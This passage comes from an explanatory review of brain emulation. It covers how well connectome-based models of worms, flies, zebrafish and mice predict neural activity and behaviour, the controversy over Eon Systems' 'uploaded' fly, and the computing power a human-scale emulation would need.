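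They then compared the results with predictions from the wiring. A stimulated neuron can affect another through intermediate cells, so they simulated the same stimulations in a model built from the connectome rather than just counting direct synapses. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly in the real worms. Across all pairs, though, R² was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

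Wrong weights could explain some of this failure. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the data, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor.

They also tested mutant worms that can't properly release chemicals from dense-core vesicles, the packets that hold neuropeptides and some neuromodulators. The wiring predicted these worms' responses better than it predicted those of normal worms, as expected if signals outside the synapses cause part of the mismatch. In 53 pairs of neurons, the response was present in normal worms and reliably absent in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the wiring. Some of the signals took less than a second, so they are not just slow changes of mood or alertness.

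The 53 pairs are only 4% of the responding pairs. The true share is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and many pairs may communicate both through synapses and outside them. But agreement remained poor even in the mutants, so dense-core signalling can't be the whole explanation. The model's assumptions about timing and how neurons combine their inputs may be wrong. If so, the poor agreement is partly due to the difficulty of building a good model from a connectome, rather than to information the connectome lacks.

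Some discrepancies don't depend on the model. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no reliable response, and a neuron called RID strongly affected three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. RID's effects were weaker or absent in the mutants. The worms were also not entirely normal, since their genetic modifications slowed them from about 0.15 mm per second to 0.02 or 0.03. Holding an animal still may also silence connections that it uses when moving.

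Peptides may matter less in larger brains because they travel by diffusion, which takes time proportional to the square of the distance. Randi and colleagues raise the possibility that this limits fast peptide signals in mammals. But slower neuromodulation also works in mammals, and it can switch the same wiring between different patterns of activity. A model needs data on which neurons release each modulator, which ones respond, and how much of it was present at a given time. Researchers could get some of the first two kinds of data from preserved tissue by labelling the right proteins.

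In the worm study, a simulation based on measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the model based on anatomy, so measured responses can substitute for missing details. Modellers have since used the same measurements to check networks with fitted parameters, as in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025). But researchers cannot stimulate every neuron in turn in a mammal.

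### How a neuron responds to its inputs

Two neurons of identical shape can behave differently if their membranes contain different numbers of each kind of ion channel. One might fire steadily and the other in bursts. Electron microscopy doesn't show which channels are present.

Modellers often fill this gap by adjusting the channels until the model's activity matches recordings. But as with Blue Brain's model, the activity can match even when the settings are wrong. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, showed how easily this happens. They built a three-neuron model of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters, and simulated more than 20 million versions with different ion channels and synaptic strengths. Over 400,000 versions, about 2%, produced a rhythm within the range of real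 lobsters, though the values for the same synapse or channel differed widely among them.

If many settings produce the same behaviour, a copy may not need the original's exact values. But versions that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently to a drug, a change of temperature or a new neuromodulator, so a model that passes one test could still fail under untested conditions.

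It also complicates the plan of filling gaps with typical values. Suppose a neuron works properly only when the product of two quantities is 4. In one animal the values are 1 and 4, and in another they are 4 and 1. Both quantities average 2.5, which gives a product of 6.25, so a neuron with the average values doesn't work even though both real ones do. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure both quantities in the same cell or learn the rule that links them.

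A neuron's shape also affects how its inputs combine. The equation at the start of this section adds up all inputs as if they arrived at a single point. In a real dendrite, inputs that arrive close together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, partly because NMDA receptors pass much more current when the local voltage is already high.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a single neuron is in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from rat cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, one hidden layer was enough.

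The imitated neuron was itself a model, so the number of layers reflects the accepted theory of these cells rather than a living cell. The result doesn't show that a brain needs all this complexity to behave normally, but it does suggest that a point neuron would be a poor substitute if precise spike times matter. Detailed neurons also require far more computation. A scan would already show the branches and the positions of their synapses, but information about the channels and receptors along each branch would have to come from molecular labels or from measurements on cells of the same type.

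### What a frozen copy could do

Even a copy with the right weights, signs and cell properties at the moment of the scan would need rules for how they change. Plasticity takes place on several timescales, and a scan records each kind at only one moment.

| Timescale | What changes | What a scan could show |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Vesicle supply and leftover calcium in the axon | Number and position of vesicles |
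| Minutes to hours | Receptors at the synapse, size of the spine | Size, and receptors if labelled |
| Days to weeks | Which synapses exist | The synapses present at death |

On the shortest timescale, a burst of spikes can strengthen a synapse, because calcium builds up in the axon and makes release more likely, or weaken it, because vesicles run out. According to Bartol and colleagues, synapses with a low initial chance of release tend to strengthen during a burst, while those with a high chance tend to weaken. These effects fade quickly, so a copy could start from typical values and soon settle into its own pattern.

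Longer-lasting changes depend on the activity of both cells. In a common textbook rule, the change in a weight depends on the time Δt from a spike in the sending cell to a spike in the receiving cell:

- If Δt > 0, Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊)
- If Δt < 0, Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋)

In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires shortly after. A₊ and A₋ set how much the synapse strengthens or weakens, and τ₊ and τ₋, often about 20 milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be. None of these four numbers is visible in an image.

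The rule is also too simple. Since a synapse often fails to release anything, a single pair of spikes says little about how active it has been. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes a synapse would have to average over to reach the precision they observed:

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

Here p is the chance of release per spike and CV is the variation within a pair, 0.083. For p = 0.1, n is about 1,300 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. For p = 0.5, it is about 145 spikes, or two and a half minutes. These are minimum times because the formula includes only one source of noise. An accurate rule would therefore need to track activity over minutes as well as milliseconds.

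A copy with no lasting plasticity, often called a frozen copy, could in principle use everything the original had already learned. It could recognise faces and keep a phone number in mind for a while through ongoing activity, but it could not remember a conversation the next day. Henry Molaison, a patient who lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953, could talk normally but formed almost no new memories of events. A frozen copy would be worse off, because it could not learn new motor skills, as Molaison still could.

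The limits of a copy with frozen synaptic weights might appear within minutes. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* estimates that an entropy measure of synaptic diversity across part of a rat's hippocampus rises about eightfold within ten minutes of training. A frozen copy would also be less stable, because living neurons adjust their sensitivity when they become too active or too quiet. Without this adjustment, a small error in the balance of excitation and inhibition could leave the copy silent or in a permanent seizure. But wrong learning rules could gradually destroy a copy that started out accurate, so freezing the weights may be safer for a short test.

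Whether a still image is good enough depends on the purpose. A few seconds of activity in a copy with fixed synapses could show whether its visual system responds to images as the original did. To find out how a brain learns from few examples, researchers would need a copy that also learns.

Software is another obstacle. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) explains that simulators usually hold the connections fixed while they update the neurons. Changing a weight is relatively easy, but adding or removing a synapse means editing the stored network while it runs, which takes a lot of computing. GeNN, a simulator for graphics processors, recently gained a flexible way to do this.

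### Watching synapses change

A single scan can't show how a synapse got to its present size. A medium-sized spine may have grown from a small one or shrunk from a large one. Researchers can scan one group of animals before training and another afterwards, but this reveals only average differences between the groups. Bartol's pairs partly get around this problem by showing that similar histories lead to similar sizes, though they don't show what those histories were. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites were no more alike than random pairs, which suggests that activity in the receiving dendrite matters as well as activity in the axon.

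Researchers observe the change directly in living mice by replacing a small piece of skull with glass, labeling some of the neurons, and imaging the same spines repeatedly over days or weeks with a two-photon microscope. Alessio Attardo, James Fitzgerald and Mark Schnitzer did this in the hippocampus, which lies deeper than the cortex, and reported in 2015 that spines there last about one to two weeks on average. If this is typical, most of the excitatory wiring a scan captured in that region would be less than a month old.

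In *Visualizing synaptic plasticity in vivo by large-scale imaging of endogenous AMPA receptors*, Austin Graves and colleagues (2021) bred mice whose own AMPA receptors glow. A synapse's brightness indicates how many of these receptors it has, which is a better sign of its strength than the presence of a spine. Using software to find the synapses, they could image hundreds of thousands of them in behaving mice.

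To work out a rule, researchers also need to know what each synapse was doing before it changed. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama (2025) recorded activity at individual synapses in mouse motor cortex while the animals learned a movement, and tracked which synapses grew stronger. They found two rules in the same neurons. Synapses on the upper dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while those on the lower dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active at the same time as the whole cell fired.

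These methods still cover only a small part of the brain, near the surface or around implanted optics, and they show only labelled synapses. A useful next step would be to image a piece of cortex during learning and then map the same piece with an electron microscope. This would connect the history of each labelled synapse to its final structure.

### Could researchers measure the rules once?

Optimists about brain emulation can reply that none of this has to be measured separately in every brain. Wiring differs between people because their experiences differ, but the molecules that change synapses come from largely the same genes. If only a few rules govern how synapses change, and each applies to a whole cell type, researchers could work them out once in living tissue and use them in every later copy.

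Some of the evidence supports this. De Kock and Feldmeyer found that the strength of connections between excitatory neurons is very consistent across species and cortical areas, and varies mostly with cell type. Fly neurons with a shared origin mostly use the same neurotransmitter. In the hippocampus, pairs of small synapses matched in size as precisely as pairs of large ones, so a single rule might apply to synapses of all sizes.

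But the number of rules may not be small. The fly's central brain has about 7,000 cell types, which would mean about 49 million rules if every ordered pair of types had its own. The real number must be far smaller, since most pairs of types never connect and many types have the same receptors, but nobody knows how much smaller. The motor cortex results count against the simplest version of the reply, because one cell type had two rules. That is still manageable if the rule depends on the part of the dendrite, which a scan would show.

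The rules also depend on conditions, which is a harder problem. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect what people remember. In the worm, even within a few minutes, stimulating the same neuron could produce a response on one trial but not the next. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuromodulation and plasticity are among the reasons. A rule measured in a slice of tissue under one set of conditions might therefore fail in a working brain.

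How much a wrong rule would matter again depends on the aim. A copy of a particular person could start with the memories stored in the original's synapses, since the scan would include them. But it would then learn differently from the original, and might overwrite old memories too quickly or too slowly. A generic brain would only need to learn about as well as a normal member of its species, so there would be more room for error. The reply would be much stronger if researchers measured a rule in one group of animals and used it to predict how individual synapses changed in another group during ordinary learning.

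## What have models built from wiring diagrams reproduced?

Modellers guess or fit the quantities that a connectome leaves out and biologists have not yet measured, then run the network and compare it with the animal. They can test whether the model predicts held-out data, meaning neural activity they did not use to build it, or the effect of a perturbation, such as switching one neuron on or off. They can also connect the model to a body and see whether it behaves like the animal.

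Perturbations are usually the hardest test of a model. A brain's activity in one minute resembles its activity in the minute before, so a program can often forecast held-out data by extrapolating, without containing anything like the brain's mechanism. Behaviour can look right because the simulated body or its controller produces most of it. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations, and they want tests to cover perturbations and embodied behaviour as well as activity.

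All of these tests need a control, because a network with enough adjustable numbers can learn many tasks whatever its wiring. Good performance alone therefore doesn't show that the connectome helped. Researchers can compare the model with one whose connections they have shuffled, or with one that is free to learn its own connections. Reassigning every connection at random changes many properties of the network at once, including how many partners each neuron has, which can range from a few to hundreds. In a stricter shuffle, a program picks two connections, A to B and C to D, and swaps their targets to give A to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and only the choice of partners changes.

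### The worm

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986, but nobody has built a model that behaves like a worm across its normal range of situations. One reason is a lack of recordings. The worm's neurons are tiny and hard to reach with electrodes, so for decades biologists could measure only a few at a time. They began recording most of the neurons in the head at once in the 2010s, and reliable ways to identify each neuron in the recordings came later. Before that, modellers had little data for estimating how strong each connection was and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, or for checking their models. When Randi and colleagues stimulated the neurons one by one, the wiring predicted the responses poorly.

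OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm in open-source software. It produced a physics engine that represents the body as elastic matter in fluid, and a tool for generating models of the nervous system at several levels of detail. The simulated body can crawl and swim, but in the best-known demonstrations the developers supplied the muscle signals themselves, as a wave of contraction travelling down the body. These demonstrations are good evidence that the body's mechanics are roughly right, but they don't test the connectome.

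BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a model of the worm's brain to a simulated body. It covers 136 of the 302 neurons, mainly those involved in sensing and movement, and represents each as a branching cell with many compartments. The modellers adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons' activity matched those recorded in real worms. The simulated body has muscles and moves through a fluid containing an attractive chemical. The chemical's concentration drove the sensory neurons, the motor neurons drove the muscles, and the resulting movement changed the concentration at the worm's head. The model approached the source in zigzags like those of a living worm.

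That is more than OpenWorm had shown, but the modellers fitted their model to these correlations, so matching them was not a prediction. Zhao and colleagues also altered the network's structure and observed the effects on activity and movement. Such experiments would be much more informative about real worms if someone made the same alterations in living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals to collect the necessary data by systematically perturbing neurons across the worm's entire nervous system.

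### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The most thoroughly tested model of a whole brain is of the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 point neurons, wired according to the female fly connectome. Each neuron's voltage follows the simple equation given earlier, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The total input to neuron i, gᵢ, fades between spikes:

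dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here τ is 5 milliseconds. 1.8 milliseconds after neuron j fires, gᵢ rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse from j to i if j is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if j is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 mV above rest, and then resets.

The signs came from software that guesses neurotransmitters from images, and the other constants came from earlier recordings and models of flies. The 0.275 mV was the only free parameter. Under these equations, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, so a resting neuron needs about 160 excitatory synapses acting together to fire.

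The modellers first activated the sugar-sensing neurons on the fly's mouthparts and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so having the same mix of weights is not enough to reproduce the response. The shuffle is a fairly weak control, though, because it breaks almost any specific path from taste to muscle.

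For a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used flies in which light activates one chosen type of neuron. They tested 106 types from the brain's feeding region and activated the same types in the model. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused extension in real flies, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 87% of types. A more informative result is that the model correctly predicted 10 of those 14.

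Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right. Excluding the 106 from the screen, 84% were right. The remaining tests were harder to pass by always giving the same answer. For example, the model predicted that silencing any of six neuron types would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and silencing five of them did.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, but not enough to override strong sugar, whereas earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to mildly salty food. When the researchers switched the neurons on in hungry flies, the flies responded less to a weak sugar solution but still fed on a strong one. The model was also tested on two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming,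 the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. It predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both do. Recordings confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excited three inhibitory neurons that cancelled its effect.

The model's failures are just as useful because they have identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore misses the effect of Phantom, a neuron type that makes real flies extend their proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that otherwise inhibits a third. The model is also wrong about Usnea, a neuron type that strongly affects feeding. When researchers disabled a gene that Usnea neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those neurons were silent.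 This suggests that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. The model has no gap junctions, hunger, learning or spontaneous activity. It shows where activity goes in the first moments after a stimulus, along sensory-to-motor pathways that were already among the best understood in the fly. Within those limits, it is the best evidence so far that wiring and predicted transmitters alone are enough to infer something about function.

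### Training the missing parameters on a task

Modellers can also use a computer to search for the missing parameters. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) assumed that the circuit behind a fly's eye is good at detecting motion, and searched for parameters that would make it so.

The network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, too many to fit separately. Because the fly's eye repeats almost the same circuit behind each of its several hundred lenses, the modellers gave all neurons of one type the same time constant and resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types the same strength per synapse. This left 734 numbers to fit.

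The researchers played clips from an animated film to the network's light-sensing neurons. A second, smaller network estimated the direction and speed of motion at each point from the simulated neurons' activity. It received only their activity at that instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the fly network had to compare the present image with earlier ones. The computer adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce the error in these estimates, without using recordings of real neurons.

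The modellers trained 50 networks from different random starting values and compared the best ten with the results of 26 published experiments. Some fly neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. The typical answer across the networks was right for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had measured this preference, and the single best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect the motion of bright and dark edges respectively, and that the neurons feeding into them have no preference for direction.

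In control experiments, networks with the real wiring but random parameters still predicted the light and dark preferences well, so the wiring and signs mostly determine these. Predicting preferred directions well also required training. Networks that used only the average wiring between cell types did badly even after training, so it also mattered which individual neurons connect.

This method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion vision in flies for decades and knew many of the answers before anyone built the model. For a brain region whose purpose is unknown, nobody would know what task to train the model on. Most of the brain also lacks the visual system's repeating layout, so a model of it would have many more numbers to fit.

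A later experiment cast doubt on whether the fly's wiring helps such a network learn. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained the same visual network and versions with random wiring to report the direction of a moving edge. The real wiring first appeared much better, with an error of 0.51 after five training steps, compared with 0.70 for the random wiring. But both networks had started from parameters already trained on the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the difference shrank to 0.002, and it stayed close to zero when the real wiring was compared with the stricter kind of shuffle.

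Dhiman's result is a good warning about controls, but weak evidence that the wiring doesn't matter. Dhiman stopped training after five or ten steps, when the errors were still around 0.5. If the software averages the error over the two coordinates of direction, as is standard, a network that always answered zero would also score 0.5, so the networks may not have learned anything yet. The stricter shuffle also left at least two thirds of the original wiring intact, because it made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections and each swap changes two connections. Dhiman compared how fast the networks learned, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues claimed that the wiring helps predict what real neurons do.

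### How many neurons would researchers have to record?

The 50 trained networks shared the same wiring but arrived at different parameters. In a 2025 study, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examined when such differences lead to different activity. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a real brain and gave a "student" network the same connections but unknown properties for each neuron. They then trained the student and checked whether its internal activity matched the teacher's.

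When the student was trained only to perform the teacher's task, it learned the task, but its neurons were often active in different patterns from the teacher's. Training it to match recordings from a small share of the teacher's neurons worked much better, and the activity of the unrecorded neurons then matched too. The known wiring makes this possible. A recorded neuron's activity depends on its inputs, so if the unrecorded neurons' activity is wrong, some of the recorded neurons' activity will be too. If training could also change the wiring, the student could match the recorded neurons with almost any activity in the others.

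The number of neurons that must be recorded depends mainly on how varied the network's activity is, rather than on the network's size. If 10,000 neurons mostly follow mixtures of 20 patterns, recording a few dozen well-chosen ones might be enough. That would greatly help in modelling mammal brains, where recording every neuron is out of reach. But the student had the right kind of equations from the start. A modeller of a real brain has to guess them, and leaving out a neuropeptide makes the equations themselves wrong, whereas a wrong threshold is only a wrong value within them. The activity of a whole brain over days is also much more varied than that of a network doing one task.

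### Zebrafish and mice

In zebrafish, the clearest success comes from a circuit that holds the eyes still. After an eye movement, neurons in the hindbrain have to keep firing at a steady rate, or the eyes drift back to the centre. They can do this by exciting each other. If a group of neurons with a natural time constant τ feeds a fraction w of its activity back to itself, the activity fades with a time constant of

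τ_effective = τ / (1 − w)

If τ is 0.1 seconds, the activity lasts about 10 seconds when w = 0.99 but only 5 when w = 0.98, so an error of 1% in the strength of the connections can halve the circuit's memory. When w is above 1, the activity grows without limit.

Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped part of a larval fish's hindbrain with an electron microscope and published a model of the circuit in 2024. The wiring diagram separated into groups of strongly connected neurons, which controlled either eye movements or body movements. A network built from the eye-movement group predicted how neurons at different places in the circuit encode eye position, and the predictions agreed statistically with recordings. Because the recordings came from other fish, they could test the typical pattern but not the prediction for each mapped neuron. The images supplied the relative strengths of the connections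 but couldn't give the overall strength precisely enough, so the modellers set it to make the neurons' activity last long enough.

ZAPBench, which Google researchers and their collaborators introduced in 2025, tests how well programs predict activity across almost the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. It uses a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it watched various moving patterns. A program receives a short stretch of activity and predicts roughly the next half minute. The organisers held back one type of pattern to test whether programs could predict the response to a new one. The best programs beat simple guesses, such as assuming that every neuron stays at its recent average.

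None of those programs used the fish's wiring, because the map of the same brain was not finished. Once it is, ZAPBench will allow a comparison that has been missing for vertebrates, between predictions made with the real connectome and predictions made with a strictly shuffled one. If the real connectome gives better predictions of activity, the wiring must add information that the recordings alone did not. But the recording measures calcium about once a second, far too slowly to detect individual spikes, and forecasting ongoing activity does not test what happens when someone switches a neuron off.

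The best predictions in mice come from a model that doesn't use wiring. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice, including the one that the MICrONS project later mapped. The network predicts how each recorded neuron will respond to a film, given data on the animal's eyes and movement. It was trained on natural films but also made good predictions for other kinds of images, such as moving dots and noise. It adapts to a new mouse with relatively little data.

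By the definitions at the start, such a network is a simulation, though people often call it a digital twin. Its layers don't correspond to the mouse's neurons and synapses, so if a researcher cut one connection in the mouse, there would be no matching connection to cut in the program. It is still useful for connectomics, because researchers can use it to predict how a neuron would respond to thousands of images that the mouse never saw, and then check whether neurons with similar predicted responses are connected.

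Others have started to build networks from the MICrONS wiring. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks whose starting weights and layout come from nearly 12,000 neurons whose activity and anatomy were both recorded. These networks did better than unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks. That could make the wiring interesting to AI developers, but doing well on a task doesn't show that a network works like the mouse's brain. The mouse-cortex simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer demonstrates computing capacity, but it doesn't show this either.

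### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The company claimed that a complete emulation of a fly brain was producing several behaviours in a body for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 model, is Eon's head of engineering.

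A few days later, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), that is much more modest than the publicity. The demonstration combines published models of the brain, the visual system and the body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals from the body model to the brain model and commands back.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
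|---|---|
| Paths from taste and touch neurons to the brain's output neurons | The female fly connectome, through Shiu's model |
| Signs of the connections | Software predictions of neurotransmitters |
| Visual system | Lappalainen's model, with real wiring and trained parameters; almost no effect on behaviour |
| How strongly food or dust stimulates the sensory neurons | Chosen by hand |
| How strongly output neurons change speed and turning | Chosen by hand |
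| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Shape and joints of the body | An X-ray scan of a fly |

The connectome therefore helped determine the action, and trained controllers carried it out. A few output neurons controlled steering, forward speed, grooming and feeding. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord, and many act in groups. The female connectome didn't include the nerve cord, so it lacked the circuits that coordinate a real fly's legs.

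Critics objected that lifelike walking can't be used to judge the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* cites an earlier video in which the same virtual body behaved very similarly without a connectome.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) ran an absurd experiment, connecting a model of the worm's brain to a simulated fly body. The model contained all 302 of the worm's neurons, and its connection strengths were set by a method similar to BAAIWorm's. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in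 total.

All the learning took place in the artificial network, and the worm's connectome only supplied it with a rich enough mixture of signals. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the connectome. This is very plausible, but they don't report testing one. The editors of *eLife*, which published the paper, judged the evidence for its basic claim solid and asked for more extensive analysis.

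The sphinx does not exactly copy Eon's method. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the pieces. Eon's account describes links the team set by hand and walking controllers that had learned to imitate flies. In either account, the connectome did not generate the walk. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, told The Transmitter that a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model was any better.

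Shiu conceded much of this. He told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The technical account also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, also objected that viewers of the video could easily think the glowing neurons were the brain that controlled the fly. Those neurons came from the visual model, while Shiu's separate model chose the actions. The foundation argues that testing an emulation means comparing its internal activity with a living fly's, not just checking whether it reaches the food. It also asks whether an "upload" has a particular animal's memories. Eon's fly does not, and it can't form new ones.

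Carboncopies goes too far, however, in suggesting that almost any signal could look like behaviour in such a body. In the 2024 control, the feeding neuron almost never fired in response to sugar when the wiring was shuffled, so a virtual fly with shuffled wiring would probably walk just as well but fail to eat. Eon could check this by running the demonstration with shuffled connections and counting how often the fly steers towards food, grooms when dusty and feeds on contact.

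Even a good result would add little to what Shiu and colleagues had already shown, since their model reproduced feeding and grooming without a body. According to the announcement, as reposted by Human Progress, that model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the model's accuracy in the 106-type screen, but its accuracy across all the tests was 91%.

### Fly wiring in video games

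Within days of the male fly connectome's publication in *Cell*, the software engineer Alex Wormuth was experimenting with it. According to Gizmodo, he announced on 6 September 2026 that he was training a simulated fly brain to play the shooting game Doom.

His program turns each frame of the game into signals for the fly's light-sensing neurons. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) counts 3,335 for brightness and 811 for colour. The signals spread through a simulation of about 166,700 neurons, and the program converts their activity into turning, moving and shooting. The developer chose which cells control which command, as IlSoftware.it points out, and the link from neurons to shooting does not exist in a real fly.

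Unlike Eon's fly, this one has a way to learn. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons that help a real fly form unpleasant memories. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to one output neuron of the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre. The wiring comes from the connectome, but the developer supplied the neuron model, the learning rule and the links to the game.

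The fly has not learned to play. After more than 7,500 rounds, it moved and fired but had killed nothing, according to Xataka's *Google mapeó el cerebro de una mosca*. In a similar project by the developer Jessica Paquette, Super Mario repeatedly jumps into a wall. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that an AI model wrote all the code and that Paquette said she made the project for fun. Reports differ on what controls the fly in a third project, which put it into Minecraft. Infobae describes its behaviours as predefined, whereas PlayGround.ru attributes its flight to the simulated neurons.

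These failures aren't evidence against the connectome, because there is no reason to expect a real fly to do better with its neurons attached to a game controller. Success would also have been hard to interpret, because the program might have learned through a convenient choice of controls, as the sphinx did through its trained decoder. Only a run with shuffled wiring would show whether the fly's connections helped.

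Wormuth cautioned that he had no evidence of learning, and PlayGround.ru reports that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. A real fly given an electric shock while smelling an odour will later avoid that odour, and biologists know many of the neurons involved. A model that learned the same association, forgot it at a similar rate and lost the ability when someone silenced the same neurons would be much better evidence of a working copy of the fly's memory circuit than any score in Doom.

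## How much computing power would a running copy need?

A single graphics processor can run a model of a fly's brain, which has about 50 million synapses. A mouse brain has roughly 4,000 times as many synapses, and a human brain over 3 million times as many. Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A simple formula gives the speed a brain model needs to keep up with a living brain:

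C = S × f × c + N × n

S is the number of synapses, f is how many times per second the program updates each one, and c is the number of operations per update. N is the number of neurons, and n is the FLOP/s each neuron needs.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two kinds of model. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point, and a synapse's effect rises and fades along a fixed curve after each spike. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses weaken with heavy use and then recover. Programs typically update the whole model every 0.1 milliseconds, so f is 10,000.

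A simple synapse needs two stored numbers, and updating both takes about four operations, or 40,000 FLOP/s. The survey's data repository gives 80,000 FLOP/s for the more detailed synapse and 3.45 million for a five-compartment neuron. For a human brain with 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, the detailed model needs

(1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 80,000) + (8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

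This sum is the source of the survey's estimate for a detailed human model. Synapses account for 98% of it.

| Brain | Synapses | FLOP/s with point neurons | FLOP/s with five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 220 billion | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Human | 170 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The mouse figures are less certain because reliable synapse counts for whole brains are hard to find. The table uses the survey's density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a brain volume of 440 mm³. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives only 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a mouse, which would fit a count of about 125 billion synapses.

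A running copy could need more computing power than either model. Both leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, so a copy could not form new long-term memories. Adding compartments would also increase the computing needed. At about 230 compartments per neuron, the neurons would need as much computing as the synapses, and highly detailed models can have hundreds. The estimates also leave out the work of fitting the model to data, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too variable to estimate. For a human copy, simulating a body and surroundings would add little, less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

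### Memory and the links between chips

Zanichelli and colleagues think that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could run the detailed human model. They put its theoretical speed at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ per chip, so 14,000 chips would be enough. But an H100 reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, dense matrices, as AI models do. In a brain, each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so the brain model would mostly have to use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. These run at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the model would need about 209,000 chips.

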